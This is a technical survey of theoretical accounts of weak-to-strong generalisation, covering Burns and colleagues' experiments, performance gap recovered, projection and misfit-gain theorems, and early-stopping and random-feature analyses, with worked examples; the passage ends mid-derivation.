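# Theories of weak-to-strong generalisation: what kernel and representation-based analyses explain and leave open

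## What is weak-to-strong generalisation, and what must a theory explain?

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable machine-learning model, trained only on the answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI coined the name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), while looking for a way to study a problem that lies mostly in the future. Developers steer language models with human judgements of their output. If later models produce work that people cannot reliably judge, those judgements will contain mistakes, and it will matter greatly whether a model trained on them reproduces the mistakes or does the task properly. To test this, the team used a small language model in place of the fallible human and a large one in place of the future system.

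A theory of weak-to-strong generalisation must explain why, in practice, the strong student does not reproduce all of its weak teacher's mistakes. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's labels, and a student that matched them perfectly would have exactly the teacher's accuracy. Burns and colleagues expected this outcome in the limit of unlimited data.

### The procedure and how to score it

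The experiment compares three models. The weak teacher is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. Its predictions on a second batch of examples serve as the weak labels. These examples are new to the teacher because on its own training data it would partly repeat the true labels. The strong student is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on the weak labels. The strong ceiling is a second copy of the larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on true labels to estimate how well the large model can do the task under good supervision.

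The gain is the teacher's test error minus the student's test error. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the gain divided by the difference in performance between teacher and ceiling. It is 0 when the student equals its teacher, 1 when it reaches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than the teacher.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the weak teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labels 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a family of image models pretrained without labels. With a modest DINO model, the student reached 60.7% and the ceiling was 63.7%, so the gain was 4.1 points and the PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. With a stronger DINO model, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The gain rose to 7.6 points, but the PGR fell to 7.6/18.3, or about 42%, because the ceiling rose by 11.2 points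 and the student's accuracy by only 3.5. A theoretical result about the student's error therefore gives a result about PGR only when the ceiling is also known.

### The experiments of 2023

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 public datasets, including science questions, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and ethical judgements, each converted into a yes-or-no classification with balanced classes. Their weak labels were soft, meaning that the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, not just its yes-or-no answers. In the chess puzzles, a model predicted the best next move. Teachers and students each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the weak label was the teacher's most likely move. The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which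 of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT.

Six observations from this work make a reasonable list of what a theory should account for.

1. Students beat their teachers. PGR was positive for almost every pairing of teacher and student. On the language tasks it exceeded 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its teacher. The paper's summary puts the recovery at about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model teaches GPT-4, although its median for the smallest teacher and the largest student is only about 25%.

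2. PGR changes with the size of both models, and the direction depends on the task. On the language tasks it rose with a larger teacher and with a larger student, and often passed 50% for the largest students. On chess it was close to zero for the smallest teachers, rose with teacher size to above 40% where teacher and student were close, and fell as the student grew. In reward modelling it was roughly 10% and almost never above 20%, even for small gaps.

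3. Larger students copy fewer of their teacher's errors. Agreement between student and teacher fell as the student grew, in all three domains. On the language tasks the fall was steepest on the examples that the teacher got wrong. Copying did not vanish: under plain fine-tuning the student agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is impossible without some shared mistakes.

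4. Training too long on weak labels hurts. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's true accuracy rose at first and then dropped well before one full pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment, as judged by true labels, added about 5 percentage points of PGR. On the language tasks it added 15 points over training to the end, and 10 points over stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels.

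5. A confidence loss helps on language tasks. This extra training term rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. For the smallest teacher and the largest student it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students it did slightly worse than plain training.

6. Full fine-tuning and linear probing differ. A linear probe is a linear classifier on the frozen final-layer features of a model. With true labels, probes averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks and full fine-tuning 82%. A model fine-tuned on weak labels and afterwards probed with true labels reached 78%.

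Later studies took measurements on other models. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group, found possible signs of consistent improvement only for a variant of the confidence loss.

The confidence loss departs from simple imitation by replacing each weak label with (1 − α) times that label plus α times the student's own prediction, where the prediction is first rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and α is 0.75, the value used for the largest students. The training target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which favours "correct" where the weak label favoured "incorrect". The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the teacher at first.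 The rounding threshold is set so that half of every batch counts as positive, which makes sense only if the classes are known to be balanced. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level teacher typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

On chess, PGR improved when the team crossed the gap in several small steps, with each model teaching the next larger one, and it improved most for the largest students. The same method gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. This fits the second observation, since a wide gap reduced PGR only on chess. For reward modelling, it helped to first train the student to predict the text of the dialogues, without any preference labels. This raised PGR by approximately 10–20%, even against a ceiling that had received the same training. The weak labels were unchanged, so the improvement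 must have come from the change in the student.

### Why the kind of error matters

The accuracy of the weak labels does not determine how well the student will do. Burns and colleagues showed this with an artificial test on a dataset of science questions. They trained teachers on only the first k features of a mid-sized model, and students on all of its features. Such a student can reproduce its teacher exactly by ignoring the additional features, and it improved very little on the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the teacher's error rate. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that teacher's accuracy, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

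Random errors are easy to explain. Statisticians have long known that a fitted curve averages out independent noise, so a theory that treated the teacher's mistakes as noise would explain little that is new. The mistakes of real small models have structure, and a theory must explain why larger students still avoid some of them.

In an extreme version of the test, the team added the teacher's verdict to every prompt, presented as an opinion to consider. The student could then match the teacher by copying the verdict, without using anything else it had learned. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from 0.8 to about 0.05 with it.

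Two features of these experiments may limit how far the six observations generalise. First, the large models had little training in predicting small models' outputs, whereas future systems may be very good at predicting what people say, and so may copy human mistakes more easily. Second, the large models may have seen the tasks, or similar ones, during pretraining, which could make the right answer unusually easy to elicit. The paper does not resolve the first concern, but the DINO experiment partly addresses the second, because those models were pretrained without classification labels.

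### The mathematical tools

The theories mostly describe both models in the language of linear regression. Two features and four inputs are enough to introduce it.

A pretrained model turns an input into a vector of features, called a representation. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose a model turns a film review into just two numbers: its tone (2 if favourable, −2 if not) and its length (1 if long, −1 if short). The task is to predict whether the reviewer liked the film, so the true label is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, whatever their length. The teacher mislabels short unfavourable reviews.

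| Review | Tone | Length | True label | Weak label | Student, least squares | Student, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, long | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Favourable, short | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Unfavourable, long | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.65 |
| Unfavourable, short | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |

A linear predictor on fixed features multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Training changes only the weights. Least-squares training on the true labels gives weights of 0.5 for tone and 0 for length, which reproduce those labels exactly, so the ceiling here is perfect. Training on the weak labels gives 0.25 for tone and −0.5 for length, which produce the predictions in the sixth column. The student's predictions differ from the weak labels because no choice of two weights can reproduce those labels.

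The kernel shows what such a student can and cannot match. It is the table of inner products between the representations of pairs of inputs, where an inner product is the sum of the products of corresponding features. For the first two reviews it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The full kernel has rows (5, 3, −3, −5), (3, 5, −5, −3), (−3, −5, 5, 3) and (−5, −3, 3, 5). A fitted linear predictor's output on a new input is a weighted sum of that input's inner products with the training inputs. Two models with the same inner products therefore learn to make the same predictions from the same labels, even if their individual features differ.

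Multiplying a table by one of its eigenvectors gives the same pattern scaled by a number, called the eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates the reviews by tone. Multiplying it by the first row of the kernel gives 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16, and the other rows give 16, −16 and −16, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 16. The length pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 4, and the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) have eigenvalue zero. Theorists usually divide by the number of inputs, here four, which gives 4 for tone and 1 for length. These are also the average squares of the two features. A large eigenvalue therefore means that the representation varies a lot between inputs along the corresponding direction.

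Projection keeps the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions and discards the rest. The weak labels (1, 1, −1, 1) equal half the tone pattern, minus half the length pattern, plus half of each of the two patterns with eigenvalue zero. The student cannot express patterns with eigenvalue zero, so least squares projects the labels onto tone and length and gets (0, 1, −1, 0). This removes part of the teacher's error, even though the student has no way to detect it. If new reviews are split equally among the four kinds, the teacher's mean squared error is 1 and the student's is 0.5. With a perfect ceiling, the PGR is 0.5.

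Ridge regression is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights. It minimises the average squared error plus β times the sum of the squared weights. This shrinks each pattern to λ/(λ + β) of its least-squares size, where λ is the pattern's (divided) eigenvalue. With β = 1, tone keeps 4/5 of its size and length keeps 1/2. All four predictions, shown in the last column of the table, now have the right sign, including the one for the kind of review that the teacher always mislabels. The mean squared error drops to about 0.42.

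Ridge regression worked in this case because the true labels followed the feature with the large eigenvalue. If length is the true criterion instead, and the teacher again mislabels the fourth review, the same penalty shrinks the correct pattern more than the error. Two of the student's four predictions then have the wrong sign, compared with one of the teacher's labels. Any theory that attributes the student's improvement to the penalty, or to early stopping, which has a similar effect, therefore needs an assumption about which features determine the true labels.

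A predictor's expected error can be divided into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictor over all the training samples it might have received, and variance is the scatter around that average. (A third part, noise in the true labels, is zero in the example.) When tone is again the criterion and the single wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of the four reviews, least squares always gives tone a weight of 0.25, half the correct value, while the weight for length is either 0.5 or −0.5 and averages zero. The shortfall in tone's weight is bias and contributes 0.25 to the mean squared error; the variation in length's weight is variance and contributes another 0.25. Ridge regression raises the bias contribution to 0.36 and cuts the variance contribution to about 0.06.

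The sum is still 0.42, but it now reflects a systematic error. A larger sample averages out the jumps caused by random errors. But if the teacher always fails on short unfavourable reviews, the weight for length is −0.5 every time, however many reviews the teacher labels. For the student, the teacher's systematic error is bias, and the hard part of the theory is to explain when a student avoids learning it.

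### Why theorists keep the features fixed

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes the three-model procedure in these terms. The teacher is a ridge regression from its own representation to the true labels. The student is a ridge regression from a different representation to the teacher's predictions, and the ceiling is a ridge regression from the student's representation to the true labels. The weak and strong models therefore differ only in their representations, sample sizes and penalties. The paper measures error as the average squared difference from the true label, which is more convenient than the classification accuracy that most experiments report, although lower squared error does not always mean higher accuracy.

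Such problems are attractive partly because they have exact solutions. One can write down the student's weights and trace every component of the teacher's error through them, which nobody can yet do for the full training of a large language model. There are also empirical reasons to study these problems, and Xue and colleagues give two that recur in this literature.

One is linear probing. Practitioners often train only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, and the description is then close to literally true. Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments with linear probes on frozen teachers and students, and found trends similar to those of full fine-tuning.

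The kernel view of fine-tuning is meant to cover the case where all the weights change. If they change only a little, the change in the model's output is approximately the sum of each weight's change times the output's initial sensitivity to that weight. This is again a linear predictor. Its features are these sensitivities, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at their pretrained values, so they stay fixed during fine-tuning. Their inner products form the neural tangent kernel. Xue and colleagues hold that the fine-tuning of large language models largely takes place in this regime.

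The sixth observation gives reason to question how far that is true. The difference between 72% for probes and 82% for fine-tuning does not refute the kernel view, because gradient features draw on every layer and a probe uses only the last. The 78% is harder to explain, because it means that training on weak labels reorganised the final layer so that the correct answer became easier to read off. A theory that takes the final-layer features as given cannot account for that change. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) suggest that the success of linear probes in the original experiments may partly explain why so much early theory stayed with linear models, and they treat the extra accuracy from full fine-tuning as what remains to be explained.

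## Which of its teacher's errors does a student copy?

A linear student on fixed features copies the errors that its features can express and drops the rest. In the film-review example, least squares halved the teacher's error by keeping only the parts that followed tone and length. The same split holds for any linear student and any teacher, provided that error means squared error, weak labels are unlimited and training puts no penalty on large weights.

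### The projection identity

A predictor can be treated as a long vector with one entry for each possible input. We define the squared size of a vector v, written ‖v‖², as the average of its squared entries, so the squared distance between a predictor and the true labels is its mean squared error. Let S be the set of predictors that the student can reach by changing its weights. Every vector v is the sum of a part Pv inside S and a part Qv at right angles to S, so ‖v‖² = ‖Pv‖² + ‖Qv‖².

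Let f be the target, meaning the true labels, and let e be the teacher's error, so that the weak labels are f + e. Training takes the student to the point of S nearest to the weak labels, which is Pf + Pe. Subtracting the target leaves Pe − Qf. These two pieces are at right angles, so

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖².

The teacher's error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², and therefore

gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖².

Li and Cai (2026) prove this identity in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a study of how to choose among several weak teachers. The student copies all of the teacher's error inside S and none of the error outside it. The student also misses the part of the target that it cannot express. The strong ceiling misses the same part, because training on true labels leads to Pf.

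Suppose that the target lies inside S and that the teacher's error has size 3 inside S and size 4 outside it. The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student copies only the part inside S, so its squared error is 9 and the gain is 16. The ceiling has zero error, so the PGR is 16/25, or 0.64.

If the target has an extra component of size 5 outside S and the teacher's error is unchanged, the student's error becomes 9 + 25 = 34, and the gain is −9. The strong model is badly suited to this task, since even its ceiling, trained on true labels, has an error of 25, the same as the teacher's. But the student can do worse than the teacher even when the ceiling does better. If the extra component has size 4.5, the ceiling's error is 20.25, below the teacher's 25, while the student's is 29.25.

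The teacher's accuracy does not determine how much of its error the student copies. If the teacher has an error of 25 and the ceiling has an error of 4, the student's error can be anything from 4 to 29, depending on how much of the teacher's error lies inside S. Li and Cai show that every value in such a range can occur.

The identity also helps explain the results of the artificial test that Burns and colleagues ran on science questions. A teacher trained on some of the student's own features makes predictions that lie inside S, so the gain is zero, whereas random label flips fall almost entirely outside S. The match is only qualitative, because the test measured classification accuracy and used finite samples.

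### From misfit to gain

Misfit is the squared size of the part of the weak labels that the student fails to reproduce, ‖Qf + Qe‖². If the target lies inside S, Qf is zero and the misfit equals the gain. In the first version of the example, both are 16. This result is attractive because misfit can be measured from the two models' predictions, without true labels.

Once the target has a part outside S, the link breaks. In the second version of the example, Qf has size 5 and Qe has size 4. If they point in the same direction, the misfit is 9² = 81. If they point in opposite directions it is 1, and at right angles it is 41. The gain is −9 every time. In general,

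gain = misfit − 2⟨Qf, Qf + Qe⟩,

where ⟨u, v⟩ is the average product of the entries of u and v. Misfit therefore overstates the gain whenever the teacher is partly right about something that the student cannot express. The student disagrees with the teacher on that point and loses by it.

A misfit of more than four times the ceiling's error still guarantees a gain. The gain can be zero or negative only if Qe is no larger than Qf, and then their sum is at most twice the size of Qf. In the example the threshold is 100, so a misfit of 81 does not guarantee a gain. Finding the ceiling's error requires true labels, however, and Li and Cai show that unlabelled data alone can leave the sign of the gain undetermined.

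### The theorem for convex students

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version for students that need not be linear. Their student searches a convex class of predictors, which means that a weighted average of any two members is also a member. All linear predictors on a representation form such a class, and so do all linear predictors whose weights stay below a set size. If the class contains the target and the student is the member nearest to the weak labels, then

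student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

To prove the theorem, let s be the student's predictions, g the weak labels and f the target. Suppose we move a small fraction t of the way from s to f. The class is convex, so the new point stays inside it, and it cannot be nearer to g than s is, because s is the closest point in the class to g. The move changes the squared distance to g by −2t⟨f − s, g − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖². When t is tiny the first term dominates, so the change can only be non-negative if ⟨f − s, g − s⟩ is zero or negative. This means the angle at s between the lines to f and g is at least 90°. The squared distance from g to f is then at least the sum of the squared distances from s to f and from s to g, which is the theorem. For an unrestricted linear student the angle is exactly 90°, and the gain equals the misfit. At an edge of a restricted class the angle can be wider, and the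 gain can exceed the misfit.

Each assumption does separate work. The representable target fixes the sign of the gain, as the example with −9 shows.

Convexity rules out classes with gaps between their predictions. Such a gap can make the student worse than its teacher even when the class contains the target. Suppose the class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 3, the target is 0, and the weak label is always 2. The student chooses 3 because it is closer to 2, so its squared error is 9, while the teacher's is 4.

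The theorem also requires the student to be the member of its class nearest to the teacher. In the film-review example, a penalty so heavy that the student always predicts 0 gives a misfit of 1 but no gain, because the student's error equals the teacher's. The theorem therefore gives no general support for increasing disagreement on purpose. Charikar and colleagues do suggest looking for teachers with large misfits, and they connect their result with the auxiliary losses of Burns and colleagues, which reduce imitation. Whether such a loss helps depends on which of the teacher's labels it leads the student to reject.

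A relaxed version of the result doesn't assume that the target is exactly representable or that data is unlimited. Let ε be the lowest error that any function in the class achieves, and n the number of weakly labelled examples. If all the functions are bounded, then with high probability the gain is at least the misfit minus correction terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Both corrections can be large. The proof includes a term of 2√(ε × teacher's error), so even an ε of only 1% of the teacher's error can lower the guaranteed gain by up to 20% of the teacher's error. Halving the n^(−1/4) correction takes 16 times as many examples.

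### How well misfit tracked gain in regression

The first experiments of Charikar and colleagues used synthetic data. A random five-layer network turned eight inputs into 16 features, and each task was a random linear function of those features. They pretrained a two-layer weak model and an eight-layer strong model on ten such tasks with 2,000 examples each. They then froze both and ran the weak-to-strong procedure with linear predictors on 100 new tasks. Gain matched misfit almost exactly. The match also held when the student had the true features, and when both representations were the true features plus noise, with less noise for the student. For linear students, the identity implies this match whenever the target lies in or very near S. The result is therefore mainly evidence that pretraining on ten tasks produced features that could express new tasks from the same family.

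A harder test used molecular data, with tasks such as predicting solubility and other physical properties. The strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. The teachers were two-layer transformers of various widths, pretrained for two epochs. Gain and misfit were again closely related. The team also tried a practical rule for choosing among students of different teachers, which was to pick the one with the smallest value of teacher's error minus misfit. Without its corrections, the theorem makes this value an upper limit on the student's error.

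| Dataset | Width of the chosen teacher | Teacher's error minus misfit | Error of its student | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on two of the three datasets, but it failed as an upper limit on the student's error. All eight students on Lipop had errors 0.04 to 0.17 above the limit. On ESOL the limit was negative for four of the eight teachers, and an error cannot be negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the correction terms were not negligible there. The rule also uses the teacher's true error, so it cannot be applied without labels.

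The same team also ran the synthetic tasks with the better representation given to the teacher instead of the student. Misfit then equalled the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. This follows from the identity, because when the teacher makes almost no errors, the gain is −‖Qf‖² and the misfit is ‖Qf‖². The same misfit can therefore accompany an improvement or a deterioration of equal size.

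The reversal also occurred without swapping the networks. With only five pretraining tasks of 250 examples each, the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one, and its disagreement with its teacher again measured a loss. A larger model is therefore not necessarily "strong" in the sense the theorem requires.

Results were more favourable in essay scoring and French review rating, where gain and misfit largely followed the same trend for students from the BERT family of language models. The trend also held in the synthetic setting when the team passed the linear output through a nonlinear function, which makes the class non-convex. These cases suggest that convexity, though sufficient for the theorem, is not always necessary.

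### Extensions to classification

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to classifiers that output probabilities. These classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the label. For fixed labels, cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), the sum over classes of p log(p/q). Squared distance and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent at another. The nearest point of a convex set satisfies the same inequality under every Bregman divergence, so the geometric argument still holds under a mild continuity condition.

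KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, KL(student‖teacher) is 0.51 and KL(teacher‖student) is 0.37. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem covers a student that minimises KL(student‖teacher), but ordinary training on weak labels, including the plain fine-tuning of Burns and colleagues, minimises KL(teacher‖student).

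A second difficulty is that logistic classifiers do not form a convex set. A logistic classifier passes a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on the same representation. The guaranteed gain is then smaller than the misfit by an amount of order 1/√k for two classes and √(c/k) for c classes.

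Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this recipe with k = 100. A small GPT-2 model taught three larger ones on four language datasets, and AlexNet taught two image models. Every language student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the correction. They attributed much of the difference to targets that the strong models could not represent, since even training on true labels left a substantial test loss.

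To check this explanation, they measured both models' losses against the strong ceiling's predictions instead of the true labels. The gain then followed the misfit more closely. This supports their diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that the student improved on the real task. For squared error and a linear student, the gain measured against the ceiling equals the misfit whatever the true labels are. In the example with a misfit of 81, the squared distance from the ceiling is 90 for the teacher and 9 for the student, so the gain against the ceiling is 81, but the gain on true labels is −9.

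*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result that applies to ordinary training. The student's error lies within C√d of the teacher's, where d is KL(teacher‖student) averaged over inputs and C is a constant. The proof doesn't assume a convex class or a representable target, but without those assumptions the bound limits only the size of the difference in error. The errors are equal if the student agrees perfectly with its teacher. If they disagree, the student may be better or worse. Since training reduces d, it also reduces the largest improvement that the bound allows.

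The same paper limits how far a student's calibration error can differ from its teacher's. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On a scale from 0 to 2, the two errors differ by at most 2√(1 − e^(−d)), where d is the disagreement between student and teacher. A disagreement of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.2, so the bound is informative only when the student imitates the teacher closely, and a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will also be badly calibrated. Yao and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models on judging the harmlessness of chatbot replies, and found that better teachers produced more accurate students. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As the teacher's size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose.

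To recover a guaranteed gain, they turned to regression with outputs between 0 and 1. They rescaled each model's outputs over all inputs into a single probability distribution and compared models by the KL divergence between these distributions. The gain is again at least the misfit, but only under an additional assumption about the models' confidence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), a companion paper by the same team, independently derived the guarantee for students that minimise KL(student‖teacher) over a convex class containing the target.

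### An expected gain without convexity

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both convexity and the representable target by averaging over repeated runs of the whole procedure. Imagine training many teachers on fresh samples, and a student on each. Several different teachers could have led to the same student, and the average of their predictions is what Xu and colleagues call the student's posterior mean teacher. For squared error they show that the expected gain is at least

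expected misfit − 2 × (student's typical error) × (student's typical distance from its posterior mean teacher),

where "typical" means the root of the mean square. If the student matches that average teacher exactly, the gain equals the expected misfit.

The difficulty now lies in the condition on the average teacher. If a teacher would make the same mistakes in every run, it is identical to the average teacher, so a student that matches the average copies those mistakes, with no misfit and no gain. The guarantee of a positive gain when the correction vanishes therefore covers only errors that vary between teachers, but a theory most needs to explain the systematic ones.

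Xu and colleagues also work out a case in which the correction does vanish. A linear teacher has random weights with variance B, and the student is a ridge regression on a very wide random layer. The ratio of weak labels to teacher weights is γ, which is below 1. As the models grow, the expected misfit approaches B(1 − γ) and the correction approaches zero. With half as many labels as weights, the gain therefore approaches B/2.

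In this example, the average teacher's predictions approach zero, because the assumptions keep its weights bounded as their number grows while each input coordinate shrinks. The weak labels are then almost entirely random scatter, and the student gains by failing to learn part of it. Fewer labels give a larger gain, and a model that always predicted zero would do better still. The calculation proves, without assuming that the student can represent the target, that a large student can improve on its teacher, but it is of little use for understanding a teacher that has learned something.

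The language-model experiments in the same paper used full fine-tuning. Students trained on the averaged predictions of several teachers had lower test losses than students of single teachers, as the theory suggests. Larger students also had lower losses, but mostly because their bias was smaller, and bias was much larger than variance throughout. The ridge example, by contrast, demonstrates a reduction in variance.

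The classification theorems favour training on KL(student‖teacher), but the empirical evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues report that reversed losses did better in most of their settings. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with its reversed form on six pairs of models. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, the reversed loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs, for example 67.45% against 66.03% when a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 14-billion-parameter one. On a harmlessness dataset, it gave lower accuracy for five of the six. The reversed loss was much more robust when they pushed the weak labels towards 50% confidence. A combination that used the reversed loss only for low-confidence labels beat ordinary cross-entropy for every pair on both datasets.

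### Where the account stops

All these inequalities take the division of the teacher's error as given. Charikar and colleagues allow the teacher to be any function, so their theorem does not use its representation, even though that representation helps determine which errors the student cannot copy. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) goes further and attributes an upper limit on the student's performance to what the teacher's features lack.

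Student size is also a problem for the projection account. If a larger student can express everything a smaller one can, its set S contains the smaller one's, and its nearest point to the weak labels is at least as close. Misfit should then shrink or stay the same as students grow. Burns and colleagues found the opposite, and so did Mulgund and Pabbaraju with frozen representations. Larger models may have different features, not just more of them, and these features may be worse at expressing a small model's mistakes. Alternatively, training may stop short of the nearest point. A student with enough independent features can fit every weak label in its training set, including the mistakes, and projection alone does not explain why it would then predict better than its teacher.

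## Why do early stopping and regularisation help the student?

A student learns some parts of the weak labels much faster than others. If the true pattern lies in the parts it learns quickly and the teacher's errors lie in the parts it learns slowly, a student that stops training early learns the pattern and only a little of the error. It can then beat its teacher even if its features could express all of the teacher's mistakes, a case in which projection alone predicts no gain. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

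### Gradient training as a filter

Consider a linear student that starts with all its weights at zero and follows the gradient of the squared error in very small steps. Each eigenvector of its kernel is a pattern of predictions, and the student learns each pattern independently of the others. Let g be the amount of one pattern in the weak labels, s the amount in the student's predictions, and λ the pattern's eigenvalue. The feature that carries the pattern has a typical size of √λ. The gradient moves its weight at a speed of √λ times the gap g − s. The prediction is the weight times the feature, so it changes at a speed of λ times the gap. Starting from zero, this gives

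s(t) = (1 − e^(−λt)) × g

after a training time t, where time is the number of steps multiplied by their size. The student's full output is the sum of all the patterns in these amounts. A pattern is mostly learned once t is several times 1/λ, and before t reaches 1/λ the student has picked up little of it.

Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The target is one unit of the first pattern. The teacher gets this right but adds 0.5 units of the second, so its squared error is 0.25. At t = 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the first pattern and 4.9% of the second. Its squared error is 0.0067² + 0.0244², or about 0.0006.

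The same filter does harm if the target is one unit of the second pattern and the teacher's error is 0.5 units of the first. At t = 5 the student has copied almost the whole error and learned 4.9% of the target. Its squared error is about 1.15, which is worse than the teacher's 0.25 and worse than always predicting zero.

| Training time | Student's error, target on the fast pattern | Student's error, target on the slow pattern |
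|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.080 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 1.151 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.385 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the unfavourable case, no stopping time gives a gain. Measuring misfit does not reveal the problem. At t = 5, misfit is 0.23 in the favourable case, where the student gains 0.25, and 0.90 in the unfavourable case, where the student loses 0.90. The misfit theorem does not cover students that stop early.

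Ridge regression, which keeps λ/(λ + β) of each pattern, favours the same patterns as early stopping but separates them less sharply. In the favourable case, its error with the best β is about 0.008, compared with 0.0006 for early stopping at the best time and 0.25 for the teacher.

### A student with nothing but more neurons

The example assumes that the teacher's errors lie in the slow pattern. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen without assuming it. The teacher and student in the paper are both random feature models, in which the first layer is random and fixed and training changes only the output weights. Neither is pretrained, and they differ only in width, the number of neurons in the first layer.

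The teacher has the best possible output weights for its neurons, as if it had trained on unlimited true labels, so its only source of error is its small width. The student is much wider, starts from zero and trains on unlimited weak labels. It can express practically everything the teacher can, so if training continues for long enough, its error rises to the teacher's. The student can outperform the teacher only if training stops before then.

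To see why the errors of a narrow network are slow to learn, suppose the inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions. Any function of such inputs is a sum of spherical harmonics, which are patterns sorted by degree. Degree 0 is constant, degree 1 varies linearly across the sphere, and degree 2 varies quadratically. There are on the order of d^k patterns of degree k. For neurons with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, the eigenvalue of a degree-k pattern is of order d^(−k−1). In 100 dimensions, the student therefore learns degree 4 roughly 10,000 times more slowly than degree 2.

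A single ReLU neuron has small components of many polynomial degrees. A teacher that combines such neurons to fit a degree-2 target also includes their higher-degree components, and it has too few neurons to cancel them all. Most of the teacher's error consists of these uncancelled components, spread over a very large number of patterns that the student learns slowly.

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues derive a student error of at most order L^1.49, where L is the teacher's error. For networks with linear neurons, the exponent is 2. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.001 in the ReLU case and 0.0001 in the linear case. The ReLU theorem requires a wide teacher, with at least on the order of d^(2k) neurons for a target of degree k.

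### The quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the student's error. If the target is scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least ¾L², where L is the teacher's error. The bound holds for any teacher and student features, including pretrained ones, and for a broad class of learning rules.

The proof needs only a little geometry. Let f be the target and g the predictions of an ideally trained teacher. The teacher's error f − g is at right angles to g, because otherwise rescaling its predictions would reduce the error. It follows that ‖g‖² and ⟨f, g⟩ both equal 1 − L. A student that starts from zero keeps between 0% and 100% of each pattern in g. This places its predictions somewhere inside the sphere that has the line from 0 to g as its diameter. The centre of the sphere, g/2, is at a distance of ½√(1 + 3L) from the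 target, and the radius is ½√(1 − L). The student's squared error is therefore at least

¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

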